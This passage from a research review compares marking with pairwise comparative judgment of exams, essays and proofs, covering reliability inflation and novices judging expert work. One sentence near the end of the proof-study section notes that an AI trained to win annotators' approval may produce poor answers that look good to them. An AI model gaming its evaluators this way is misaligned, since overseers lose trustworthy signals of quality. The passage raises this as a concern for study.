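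*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) tested the proposed comparison directly. Sixteen students saw one line at a time, from a set of eight lengths, and judged how many steps longer or shorter each line was than the one before. When the length had not changed, they recognised this only 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, and for the larger jumps they did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues then calculated how accurately people would identify lines if they relied on these judgments. The predicted accuracy was much lower than the accuracy in their ordinary identification task, and the advantage for lines at the ends of the range disappeared.

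A separate group of students matched a target line to one of all eight lengths shown on the screen. Their errors followed roughly the same pattern as errors in the identification task. Guest and colleagues infer that people identify a line by comparing it with stored memories of the whole set. They note that students in the relative task got feedback about the size of each jump but not about the line's place in the set, whereas the relative model assumes that listeners have feedback about place. Models based on stored memories also have trouble explaining contrast. A leading hybrid model fits the data on repeated stimuli only by assuming that people use the previous stimulus on 62.5% of trials.

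The experiment is stronger evidence that people misjudge how far apart two stimuli are than that they misjudge their order. In one of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, people's answers put a tone on the wrong side of the previous one only 1.2% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether people compare a stimulus with the last one or with one stored in memory, but under either view people could be good at choosing between two stimuli and poor at identifying one.

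Practice can raise the limit, though early studies found only small gains. Rouder and colleagues reported a larger gain in 2004 and suggested that people mainly get better at judging large differences between successive stimuli. In 2011, Dodds and colleagues found that practice reduced contrast but not assimilation, which doesn't easily fit that explanation. Musicians with absolute pitch can name dozens of notes. The five-category limit is therefore typical of people with ordinary experience of a stimulus, and an examiner who has marked for twenty years might do better.

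### From tones to exam scripts and proofs

Laming began with a teacher marking a bundle of exam scripts, where each mark may depend on the script before it. Nobody can check this directly because nobody knows the true marks, so Laming used tones instead. A listener judging tones makes a long series of similar judgments, as the teacher does. Laming acknowledges that the results may not carry over to marking, but he points out that the same teacher could take part in the laboratory experiment, so any difference must come from the material being judged.

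Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, a paper from a Cambridge exam board, applies the limit to grades. He suggests that English A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, probably had five pass grades because people can reliably distinguish only about five categories. He argues that if all judgments are comparisons anyway, examiners should compare scripts directly.

However, the limit applies to a single judgment along one dimension, and most exam marks are totals of several judgments. Ten questions with five possible marks each give 41 possible totals, but a marker never has to distinguish more than five levels at a time. Pollitt accepts that small judgments make markers agree more. He objects that adding them up may not measure the overall quality of the work, and experiments with tones are not relevant to that objection.

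People can also distinguish more categories when stimuli vary in several ways. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a sound, including its pitch, loudness and duration, and had listeners rate each one separately. The ratings carried 7.2 bits in total, equivalent to about 150 categories. That is only 1.2 bits per property, or just over two levels of each. A reader of an essay may likewise form a detailed overall impression while judging each quality only roughly. To choose between an essay with a better argument and one with better organisation, the reader must also decide how much weight to give each quality, and no physical measurement can determine those weights.

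Irrelevant properties are also harder to exclude. Lockhead once changed the pitch of the tones halfway through an experiment on loudness, and the participant came out of the booth to report a fault in the equipment. He argues that people perceive whole objects and can't isolate one feature on request. If so, asking judges to compare only the reasoning in two answers won't stop them from noticing which is longer.

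The advantage of comparing tones also depends on hearing them close together in time. Memory for pitch fades quickly, even in silence, and hearing a similar tone in between weakens it further. This gives some support to Bramley's worry about judges who must remember one long script while reading another. Two short outputs on a screen are easier to compare because the judge can look back and forth. Reference examples may help less than expected. When Pollack played a labelled tone before the one to identify, people became much better at recognising that same tone, but not its neighbours.

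The most important difference is in what the judge can perceive. Pollack's listeners could hear the differences between his tones and had trouble only attaching the right numbers to them, a problem that comparison avoids. Comparison would not help someone who can hear nothing above 8,000 Hz choose between tones of 10,000 and 12,000 Hz. A reader who cannot follow either of two proofs may be in the same position when asked which is valid.

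Training can sometimes supply the missing perception. *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, an article on how examiners mark the exams pupils in England and Wales take at sixteen, gives the example of chess masters, who can see the strength of a position instantly. For them, comparing two positions may be quite like comparing two tones. A beginner might count the pieces instead. He or she would compare the counts accurately and consistently, but would choose wrongly whenever the stronger position had fewer pieces.

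## Exam trials of marking against comparison

Examiners know the subject, have marked similar work before, and can both grade an answer and say which of two is better. If they mark and compare the same kind of work, any difference in the results should come from the method and not from a lack of knowledge. These two causes are harder to separate when the judges are students.

### Ranking and marking history answers

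The Ofqual study by Holmes and colleagues used answers from the 2016 AS-level in history, an exam that students in England can take a year before their A-levels. The researchers chose one question from each of three exam boards and collected 60 answers per question. All three questions asked students to analyse historical sources, and markers disagree more about such questions than about most others on the same papers. Between 12 and 15 examiners worked on each question, including the principal examiner, who sets the standard that other markers follow.

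Each examiner both ranked and compared the answers. To rank them, they put paper copies of all 60 in order, using as reference points six or seven example answers that the principal examiner had already ranked. To compare them, they chose the better answer in each of 60 random pairs shown on a screen. For a companion study, six to eight examiners per question had marked the answers in the ordinary way. The examiners who ranked and compared used a diagram of the qualities of a good historical answer instead of the mark scheme, so the trial changed the criteria as well as the method.

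Examiners agreed with the principal examiner about equally well whether they ranked or marked. The correlation between an examiner's order and the principal examiner's averaged 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, which is not a significant difference. Agreement among the examiners was similarly modest, with average correlations of 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. The principal examiner's order is only one expert's opinion, so all these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

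The paired comparisons had an SSR of 0.87 to 0.88, which looks much better. But it reflects the whole panel's choices, 23 to 27 for each answer, while 0.59 describes a single examiner. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives an idea of how much pooling matters. If two markers correlate at r, the average of n markers has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between two markers is 0.53, the average of seven markers would have a reliability of 0.89. Pooling several people's judgments could therefore explain all of comparison's apparent advantage over marking.

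For a fairer comparison, Holmes and colleagues checked how well each method's order predicted the same students' marks on the other paper of the qualification. This correlation, called predictive value, averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 over the three questions for all three methods. The order from comparisons also correlated at about 0.85 with the order from average marks, so the two methods seem to have rewarded mostly the same things.

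### Turning marks into comparisons

In a comparison exercise, many judges usually see each script, each judgment is simpler than marking, and a statistical model combines the results. An exam board normally has one examiner mark each script and reports that mark unadjusted. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried to find out which of these differences matters.

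The data covered 150 essays of about 500 words each from a 2014 GCSE exam in English Language. Sixteen experienced markers compared the essays in random pairs, and each essay appeared in 13.4 comparisons on average. Another 17 examiners, who had not marked this exam paper before, each marked all 150 essays out of 40.

Benton and Gallacher used these marks to create artificial comparisons. They kept the list of pairs from the real exercise but replaced each judge's choice with one based on the marks of the marker with the same number. For example, the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, so the artificial winner was whichever essay the first marker had given the higher mark. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They then fitted the same kind of model to the artificial choices as to the real ones. The two exercises therefore had the same pairs and the same analysis,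 but people had compared essays side by side only in the real one.

The researchers tested each set of scores against the same students' results in an English Language task that teachers had marked in school and in the whole English Literature GCSE.

| How the essays were scored | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with school task | Correlation with Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
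| One mark, adjusted for the marker | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons of random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, but artificial comparisons did about as well. By the earlier calculation, comparisons of nearly equal items beat scores only if seeing the items together makes each impression about 20% less noisy. These examiners showed no sign of that reduction in noise.

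Part of the comparisons' advantage over a single mark came from the statistical analysis. Benton and Gallacher subtracted each marker's average from that marker's marks and divided by the marker's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in how much of the scale markers use. This recovered a third of the comparisons' advantage on the school task and half of it on the Literature GCSE. An exam board that gives each marker a random sample of scripts could make the same adjustment.

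The rest came from having many judgments per essay. The bottom two rows of the table also show how much information is lost when only the choice is recorded. When the researchers averaged the marks, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.74. When they kept only which essay in each pair had the higher mark, the correlations fell to 0.56 and 0.65. These artificial comparisons drew on the same marks, but used only about 13 of the 17 for each essay.

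Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgment is a form of multiple marking with a very simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics". Each correlation rests on only about 125 students, so differences of two or three hundredths mean little, and the study covered a single exam. Comparison's remaining strength is speed. Judging a pair took 3.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes per essay, while marking an essay took roughly seven. The seven minutes is an estimate from markers' questionnaire answers, but if it is roughly right, a quick choice between two essays was about as useful as a choice derived from two much slower marks.

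They also checked whether quick choices depend more on length. Very short essays got low scores under both methods, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. The pattern for comparisons was much the same as for the principal examiner's marks. These judges were experienced markers of the paper, so the finding is weak evidence of how judges without that experience would treat a long essay.

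Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, examined individual decisions before any model had combined them. Gill used 20 sets of data from earlier trials in geography, sociology, English and mathematics. For each pair of scripts, Gill compared the examiner's choice with the choice implied by the original exam marks, checking which agreed better with the difference between the two students' marks on their other papers. The original marks agreed better in 16 of the 20 sets. In one English Language trial, for example, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for direct comparisons.

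The 20 sets came from ten exercises, some of which Gill split by exam session, so they are not fully independent. The four exceptions came from two of the ten. The result is still striking because different examiners had usually marked the two scripts, so differences in severity put marking at a disadvantage. Gill suggests that when examiners compare scripts, they either reward different skills or make poorer decisions. The material may also matter, because a mark for a whole script generally adds up separate judgments of several questions, while a judge comparing two scripts has to weigh everything at once.

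### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

The 150 English essays also show what can happen when a computer uses earlier results to choose the pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a system that a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, first used for design portfolios. The first round pairs items at random. In the next three, each item is paired with another that has the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the computer estimates every item's score at the end of each round and looks for pairs whose scores are about 0.67 apart, so that the stronger item should win two times out of three. Such a pair gives about 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair.

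Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared an adaptive exercise with one that used random pairs. The adaptive exercise had an SSR of 0.97. The random one had an SSR of 0.70 in their first analysis and 0.72 in the version that Benton and Gallacher used. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with an outside measure rises with the square root of the score's reliability, so a real increase from 0.72 to 0.97 should have raised the correlations in the table from 0.57 and 0.61 to about 0.66 and 0.71. The adaptive scores correlated at 0.51 and 0.58, slightly lower than the random ones.

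Vitello and Bramley measured the inflation by having judges compare every possible pair within a subset of the essays, so the computer did not choose the pairs. Based on these comparisons, the reliability of the adaptive scores was about 0.82.

Bramley and Wheadon could get a high SSR from random choices because the pairings depended on earlier results. Suppose the judges toss a coin for every choice. After the first round, half the items have a win and half have a loss. In the second round, winners meet winners and losers meet losers, so the only comparisons between the two groups are still those from the first round, all of which the winners won. A model fitted at this point would place the groups far apart, although no item is better than any other. Later rounds mix the groups and weaken the effect, but an item with a lucky start still tends to meet others with good records, and winning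 half its comparisons against them earns it a high score. This spreads the scores out, which raises SSR.

The usual statistical correction does little to prevent this. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that most studies which use the No More Marking platform adjust each item's number of wins, w, out of m comparisons to

w + 0.3 × (1 − 2w/m)

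The standard correction counts an item that won all 20 of its comparisons as having won 19.7, which stops its score from becoming infinite and pulls it towards the middle. But under adaptive pairing a strong item meets strong opponents and wins only about half the time. If it wins 11 out of 20, the correction changes this to 10.97, so its score hardly moves, however exaggerated it is. Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments of 100 items under each of several conditions. The standard correction greatly reduced the bias with random pairs but not with Swiss pairing. A correction based on an item's estimated chance of beating all the other items, including those it never met, worked better. They also propose removing the bias by bootstrapping, which estimates an error by repeating the analysis on many artificial data sets.

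How much adaptive pairing inflates SSR depends on the judges. Kimbell describes two studies of mathematics work in which separate panels' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of about 0.9. For International Baccalaureate essays on the theory of knowledge, SSR was 0.95 but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In 2018 the system's developers showed by simulation that the inflation is greatest in early rounds and when judges are poor at telling the items apart. SSR is therefore most misleading for the judges whose reliability researchers most need to check, those who may not be able to recognise the better item.

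The developers' solution was to keep the items in each pair at least 1.5 apart and to distrust scale separation reliability (SSR) before at least 15 rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that this was sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth using when random pairs give a secure result only a little more slowly. According to Hamilton and Tawn, No More Marking had already stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concerns about inflated reliability.

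### The cost in time

Comparison requires repeated judgments, which take time that examiners could use in other ways. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested Benton and Gallacher's suggestion that marking could be simplified so that several people could mark each essay in the time one marker takes now.

Under the ordinary scheme for these GCSE English essays, a marker first decides the work's level and then chooses a mark within it, such as 13, 14, 15 or 16. The simplified scheme uses only levels, worth up to six points for content and organisation and up to four for technical accuracy. In early 2021, ten examiners used the simplified scheme, and each essay was marked five times. Fifteen examiners, including those ten, compared pairs of essays and also ranked packs of ten. Each method used a different set of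 150 essays from the June 2019 exam, so that remembering an essay could not speed up anyone's work. Predictive value was the correlation between a method's results and the students' marks for a similar essay on another paper.

The researchers dropped one examiner whose choices didn't fit well with the others', which left 18.67 comparisons per essay. They also repeatedly removed judgments from the data to work out what fewer comparisons would have achieved.

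| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mark | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (from other studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Simplified mark | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Simplified marks | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Simplified marks | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
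| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Ten comparisons per essay here means that each essay appears in ten pairs, so 1,000 essays need 5,000 comparisons. The guideline in Jones and Davies would require twice as many. At 3.65 minutes a pair, the examiners would need 304 hours. Marking each essay three times by the simplified method, at 3.13 minutes a mark, had the same predictive value of 0.71 and would take 157 hours, only slightly longer than marking each essay once in the ordinary way.

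The study's limits mostly affect the comparison between the new methods. Each method had different essays, so some of the differences may come from the essays, and none of the differences in predictive value between the methods was statistically significant. The ranking essays seem to have been harder to predict from, since ordinary marks also did slightly worse on them. The evidence that the new methods beat a single ordinary mark is firmer, because the researchers could compare each new method with ordinary marking on the same essays. Three simplified marks predicted significantly better than one ordinary mark, and so did the full set of comparisons.

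The reliabilities of 0.84 for marks and 0.75 for comparisons are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Walland and Benton calculated the 0.75 by dividing the variance of the scores by the sum of that variance and the mean squared error. They used this instead of the usual SSR formula because simulations showed that it was more accurate for their data. The usual formula gives an SSR of 0.66 for ten comparisons per essay and −0.62 for four, although a proportion can't be negative. Even the alternative figure of 0.38 for four comparisons seems too low. If reliability had fallen from 0.87 to 0.38, predictive value should have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.61. When Holmes and colleagues removed comparisons from their history data, SSR also fell faster than predictive value. A ranking based on few comparisons may therefore be reasonably good even when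 its reliability figure is low.

Estimates of how long comparison takes relative to marking disagree, partly because they were calculated differently. Benton and Gallacher found that comparisons took about as long as triple marking but predicted no better than double marking. Holmes and colleagues estimated that for one history question, five comparisons per answer, or 12.5 minutes, would match double marking, which they put at up to 30 minutes. But they hadn't timed the marking and assumed it took about as long as ranking. They also used the smallest number of comparisons that would be enough, while Benton and Gallacher counted all the comparisons in their exercise. Holmes and colleagues warn that an exam board couldn't safely plan for the minimum, because the model begins to break down with slightly fewer comparisons.

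Walland and Benton's results fit both findings. Four comparisons per essay predicted nearly as well as one ordinary mark and took somewhat less time, so comparison can roughly match ordinary marking when the aim is modest. But it looks slow next to simplified marking. Eight comparisons per essay took 243 hours and gave a predictive value of 0.69, while two simplified marks took 104 hours and gave 0.68.

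Benton and Gallacher's study and Gill's both used other marks as the test, which might have favoured marking. Walland and Benton refer to a follow-up that addressed this by also scoring the second essay from comparisons. The predictive value of comparisons did not change.

The examiners differed widely in speed. Most took between two and six and a half minutes over a typical pair, but one took 38 seconds and another 59. These two examiners' choices fitted the panel's ranking about as well as their slower colleagues' choices did, whereas the examiner whose data the researchers removed took five and a half minutes. Perhaps experienced examiners recognise a good essay almost at once, or perhaps the features someone can notice in half a minute, such as fluency and spelling, usually go with quality in essays of this kind. Either way, agreement with the panel doesn't show that a judge has read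 the work closely.

These figures leave out the time for training and checking markers, and for writing the mark scheme. Comparison may save some of that time. The simplified scheme was quick partly because experts had already described what an essay at each level looks like. Without such help, grading may be worse than comparing even for experts. Gill cites a 2013 study by Gill and Bramley of the judgments examiners make when they set grade boundaries. The examiners were better at comparing scripts than at judging the quality of a script by itself.

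## Experiments with judges who lack the knowledge being tested

The exam trials used judges who could mark the work as well as compare it. To test how well people who can't mark the work can compare it, researchers give the same work to a panel that knows the subject and a panel that doesn't, then correlate the two sets of scores. They usually divide judges into experts, peers who have done the task, and novices who have neither training nor experience in it. The experts' scores are treated as correct, so the test depends on how accurate they are.

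### Pupils judging answers about fractions

In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) had 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 in three English schools assess 24 answers from another school to a question about ordering fractions by size. They randomly assigned pupils within each school to compare or rate the answers. The 76 pupils who compared chose the answer in each pair that showed the better understanding of fractions. The other 81 saw one answer at a time and moved a slider between 0 ("could not be worse") and 100 ("could not be better"). The pupils received no training or marking criteria.

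Eight mathematics educators compared the same answers, and one educator rated them. Jones and Wheadon also had the predicted exam grades for 14 of the pupils who wrote the answers.

| Correlation | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| With experts using the same method | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Between schools A and B | 0.93 | −0.28 |
| Between schools A and C | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Between schools B and C | 0.85 | −0.17 |
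| Average between schools | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| With predicted exam grades | 0.72 | −0.03 |

These pupils seem to have been unable to grade the answers but able to recognise the better one. Experts could do both, and the slider worked reasonably well for someone who knew the subject, since the single educator's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the eight educators' comparisons.

The study used only 24 answers, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with experts runs from about 0.68 to 0.93 for comparing and from −0.34 to 0.46 for rating. The difference is still too large to be an accident of sampling. The test was also harder for the ratings, which were checked against one educator's opinion. That can't explain the whole result, because the ratings also failed to agree between schools or with predicted grades, and neither of those checks involved the educator.

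The teacher encouraged pupils to talk to their neighbours while they judged. Conversation might increase agreement within a class, but it cannot produce agreement between schools. The 0.85 therefore describes how well groups of pupils judge when they discuss the work, which may be better than the same pupils would judge alone.

The pupils also had some of the knowledge the question tested. They had studied fractions, the researchers left out each school's lowest mathematics class, and every pupil had a strip of paper showing the correct order, so they could check part of each answer directly. Jones and Wheadon counted the steps needed to correct each answer's list of fractions, and this count correlated at −0.40 with the scores from comparisons. The order of the fractions can account for only about a sixth of the variation in those scores, so the pupils must have responded to other things,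 such as the explanations.

The failure of the ratings is the hardest result to interpret, because they were worse than ordinary noise would predict. Each school made about 55 comparisons per answer, and scores from different schools correlated at 0.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the answers' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.67, excluding measurement error. Judges would choose the better of two answers one standard deviation apart about 66% of the time. If pupils' ratings had been no noisier than their comparisons, the average of 25 ratings from one school would have correlated at about 0.89 with the average from another. Ratings three times as noisy would still have correlated at nearly 0.5.

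Pupils who could see differences between answers therefore recorded almost none of them on the slider. They may have had no stable idea of what 40 or 70 meant, or they may have moved the slider without much thought. Students elsewhere have done much better at grading without criteria. Jones and Wheadon cite a meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch, which found a correlation of 0.72 between students' overall marks and their tutors' marks across 17 such studies, mostly in universities. Jones and Wheadon also say that the slider does not represent ordinary peer marking. The experiment is good evidence that these pupils could compare the answers, but weaker evidence that comparing generally beats grading by this much.

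### Calculus students and complete novices

The novices in Jones and Alcock's study knew much less about the subject than these pupils did. The test asked first-year mathematics students to describe the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of a function with three parts:

f(x, y) = 0 if x < 0

f(x, y) = x² if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

f(x, y) = −x if x ≥ 0 and y < 0

The function is not continuous. At x = 1, for example, its value jumps from −1 to 1 when y reaches 0. Students saw the question six days in advance and had 15 minutes and one side of paper to answer it.

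Three groups then compared pairs of answers from a set of 168, choosing the one in each pair that showed the better conceptual understanding. The groups were 193 of the students, 20 experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates), and the nine novices (social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus). The novices practised by ranking three sample answers. To make the groups comparable, Jones and Alcock split the experts and the students each into two halves and used 1,217 choices from each half, the same number as the novices made.

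Scores from the two halves of the expert panel correlated at 0.86, and those from the two halves of the student panel at 0.72. The students' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77, and the novices' at 0.64. If the scores were normally distributed, the students' scale would put about 78% of randomly chosen pairs in the experts' order, and the novices' scale about 72%. Some of the gap between students and novices comes from the amount of data, because the students' figure combines both halves of their panel. With only as many choices as the novices made, the students' correlation with the experts would have been about 0.71.

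The novices also had the highest SSR, at 0.97, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the two expert halves and 0.73 and 0.86 for the two student halves. Much of the novices' apparent consistency may be an artefact, because the computer chose the pairs adaptively, which inflates SSR. The inflation was probably worst for the novices because their data included the whole adaptive sequence, while each half of the expert data held only part of a sequence that also depended on the other half's choices.

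The novice group also consisted of just nine people, who each made about 135 choices. If one of them personally preferred scripts with diagrams, SSR would count that preference as a property of the scripts. Jones and Alcock kept the novices as a single group, so there is no split-half figure to compare with the 0.97.

Jones and Alcock had expected the novices to do badly because they would have to rely on surface features. To see whether length could explain the novices' success, the researchers used the size of each scanned file as a rough measure of how much a student had written. File size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' scores, so both groups tended to favour longer answers, and to the same degree.

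Length explains only a little of the agreement, though. Controlling for file size in both sets of scores would lower the correlation between novices and experts from 0.64 to about 0.55, so the novices must have used something else related to quality. In interviews, they justified their choices by presentation alone, while the experts and, to a lesser extent, the students also discussed the mathematics. One expert rejected an answer because it called the function continuous. A novice preferred an answer for its clearer diagrams and "more strategic structure", but admitted to not really understanding the maths. It is hard to know how typical this was, because only three novices were interviewed, and people can't always report what influenced them.

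The students had a different weakness, a common misconception that could affect the whole panel. One student complained that at least half the answers they had read called the function continuous everywhere, and worried that the people who wrote them would mark a correct answer wrong. The students still agreed fairly well with the experts. The system accidentally showed students their own answer 29 times, and they preferred it every time, so Jones and Alcock removed those choices.

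Jones and Sirl (2017), in *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*, repeated the exercise with another calculus class and fixed some of the earlier problems, including scripts that were blurred on screen. The 132 students made 3,258 choices, with a split-half reliability of 0.80. In a survey, 71 students rated accuracy as the strongest influence on their choices and the quantity of ink as one of the weakest. But one wrote that they had mostly compared the scripts with their own answer, because nobody had told them the right one. A student who judges this way will favour scripts that contain the same mistakes as their own answer.

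To check the validity of the students' judgments, the lecturer and a doctoral student made 50 comparisons each, and neither differed unusually from the students' consensus. This is weak evidence, because the check would detect only a large disagreement. The students' scores correlated at 0.26 on average with the same students' results on seven other assessments, which is close to the 0.31 correlation among those assessments.

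### Short typed answers

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, asked 130 undergraduates and 45 mathematicians to explain what mathematicians mean by proof in 40 words or fewer, and typed all 175 answers in the same format. Unlike the calculus novices, the judges could not use handwriting, diagrams or layout, and the word limit left little room for differences in length.

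A panel of 29 mathematicians and a panel of ten people who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16 compared the answers. Each answer appeared in about 22 comparisons by mathematicians and 21 by non-mathematicians. The mathematicians' scores had an SSR of 0.83 and a split-half reliability of 0.68, compared with 0.66 and 0.39 for the non-mathematicians' scores. The two panels' scores correlated at 0.54.

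The non-mathematicians may have agreed less with each other because typing and the word limit removed surface features that they could all have judged by. A novice who sees a full page beside a few scrawled lines has an obvious basis for choosing, and other novices will probably use the same one. Without such a cue, each judge may fall back on a personal preference. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different questions and judges, and SSR figures from an adaptive exercise can't show that the calculus novices agreed more. Alternatively, short accounts of proof may be harder to tell apart. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving novices and experts the same answers in handwritten and typed form. If it is right, the novices' split-half reliability should fall when the answers are typed, and the experts' should fall less.

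Experts may rely on some of the same cues. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, changed one surface feature at a time in scripts from a GCSE physical education exam, using ten scripts for each feature. Volunteers copied out the scripts, and ten experienced examiners ranked them in packs of four. Each examiner saw only one version of any script.

When the researchers replaced wrong answers with blanks, the script's position fell by the equivalent of about five marks out of 60 (p = 0.026), although wrong answers and blanks both earn zero. Making the handwriting easier to read raised the script by nearly five marks, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Correcting the spelling and grammar or tidying crossings-out changed its position by about one mark, well within the margin of error. Some of the handwriting effect is reasonable,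 since an examiner can't reward an illegible answer. But one examiner admitted that neat writing could make them feel more positive towards a script.

This complicates any study that uses experts as the standard. If novices and experts both like neat, complete-looking answers, they will agree for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. This preference may explain some of the novices' 0.64 correlation with experts in the calculus study, and some of the 0.45 correlation between file size and the experts' scores.

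### Noise and shared error

When a panel's judgments correlate poorly with those of experts, the panel may be consistently rewarding the wrong thing, or rewarding roughly the right thing with a lot of noise. More judgments would help only in the second case. To tell the two apart, researchers can divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. This estimates what the correlation would be if both panels had made unlimited judgments.

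The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of each full panel from its split-half figure. The full expert panel's reliability is 0.92 in the calculus study and 0.81 in the proof study. Nobody knows the calculus novices' true reliability, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Panel | Correlation with experts | Panel's reliability | Correlation without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus students | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
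| Calculus novices, if their SSR is accurate | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Calculus novices, if they were as inconsistent as the non-mathematicians | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Non-mathematicians judging accounts of proof | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

These estimates are rough, since the formula doesn't strictly apply to comparisons and the split-half figure for the non-mathematicians comes from groups of only five. Using SSR instead of the split-half figure for the proof study lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.73. On either estimate, noise seems to have been a large part of the non-mathematicians' problem, and what they agreed on was fairly close to what the mathematicians valued. If the calculus novices' SSR of 0.97 is believable, hiring more of them would not have improved their ranking much, but if it isn't, a larger panel might have done as well as the students.

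Even a high corrected correlation doesn't mean the judges understood the work. In the proof study, the mathematicians' own accounts scored 1.66 higher than the undergraduates', on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.48. A judge who could only tell which answers came from professionals, perhaps because they were better written, would have had a correlation of about 0.49 with the experts, and the non-mathematicians' correlation was hardly better at 0.54. Two of the non-mathematicians worked professionally with English and were presumably good at noticing polished prose.

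The mathematicians mostly rewarded answers that described a proof as an argument or a chain of reasoning. This idea appeared in 80% of the mathematicians' accounts and 21% of the undergraduates'. A non-mathematician could learn to look for it without being able to follow a proof. They would then do well at ranking these answers, but that skill would not carry over to judging actual proofs.

All these results also depend on who wrote the answers. The calculus students were writing for mathematicians and had no reason to make a poor answer look good to a social scientist. An AI trained to win annotators' approval may produce poor answers that look good to them.

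### Essays by language learners

People recruited online have matched specialists almost exactly at judging essays by learners of English. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot repeated an earlier study in which linguists compared 50 essays from the TOEFL, an English test taken mainly by people who want to study abroad. They replaced the linguists with 37 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each judge made ten comparisons, choosing the essay by the more advanced English speaker. More than half of the linguists had training in judging writing, compared with 7.5% of the Prolific judges.

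The crowd had an SSR of 0.944, against 0.937 for the linguists after the same number of comparisons. Adaptive pairing probably inflated both figures, but it did not inflate the correlation of 0.90 between the two panels' rankings. Essays moved by an average of five places out of 50 between the two rankings, and none moved by more than 15. The essays' official grades of low, medium or high explained 53% of the variation in the crowd's ranking and 50% in the linguists'.

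The two panels sometimes disagreed with the official grades in the same way. For example, both ranked an essay fairly high that the official graders had put in the lowest group. The essay was coherent and used sophisticated words, but it had many spelling and grammar mistakes. The crowd's 370 comparisons took about 12 hours to collect and cost £336, while the linguists had taken about three months.

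These judges mostly lacked grading experience, but they knew the language. A native speaker can recognize that a sentence is wrong without being able to name the rule, but someone who has never studied calculus can't do the same for a claim about continuity. Thwaites and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, because not all native speakers have the academic English needed to judge an argumentative essay. They suspect that education also matters, but they did not record how much their judges had.

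Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the essays ranged from beginner to advanced. In follow-up work, the same team found that comparing became much harder when the essays were closer in quality, and that crowds then needed more comparisons than linguists to reach satisfactory validity. In a conference abstract, *Comparative judgement for L2 writing assessment* (2023), they warn against accepting less valid results because novices cost little.

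Thwaites and colleagues describe a similar 2020 study by Sims and others that used 60 learner essays. Novices' scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.92 with earlier expert grades, and trained raters' scores at 0.94. The novices were students minoring in teaching English to speakers of other languages, so they weren't complete beginners either.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on expertise, covering 49 comparison exercises. Across all the exercises, a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and an SSR of 0.90 took 26 to 37. Novices could produce scales as reliable as those of peers and experts but needed more comparisons per item. Novice panels were also less likely to reach the point at which further comparisons barely raised reliability. These differences fit the idea that novices are noisier judges. But the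 meta-analysis measured only reliability, so it can't show whether the novices' scales measured the same quality as the experts'.

### Whether expert comparison is valid by definition

If novices sometimes agree with experts, it is harder to say what expertise contributes. Some advocates of comparative judgment argue that an expert panel's ranking needs no outside check, because quality in a field is whatever its experts collectively recognise. If many judges agree which piece is better, Pollitt asked in 2009, "isn't that the best evidence for validity we could ask for?" Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument, and object that it depends on experts but its advocates rarely define who counts as one.

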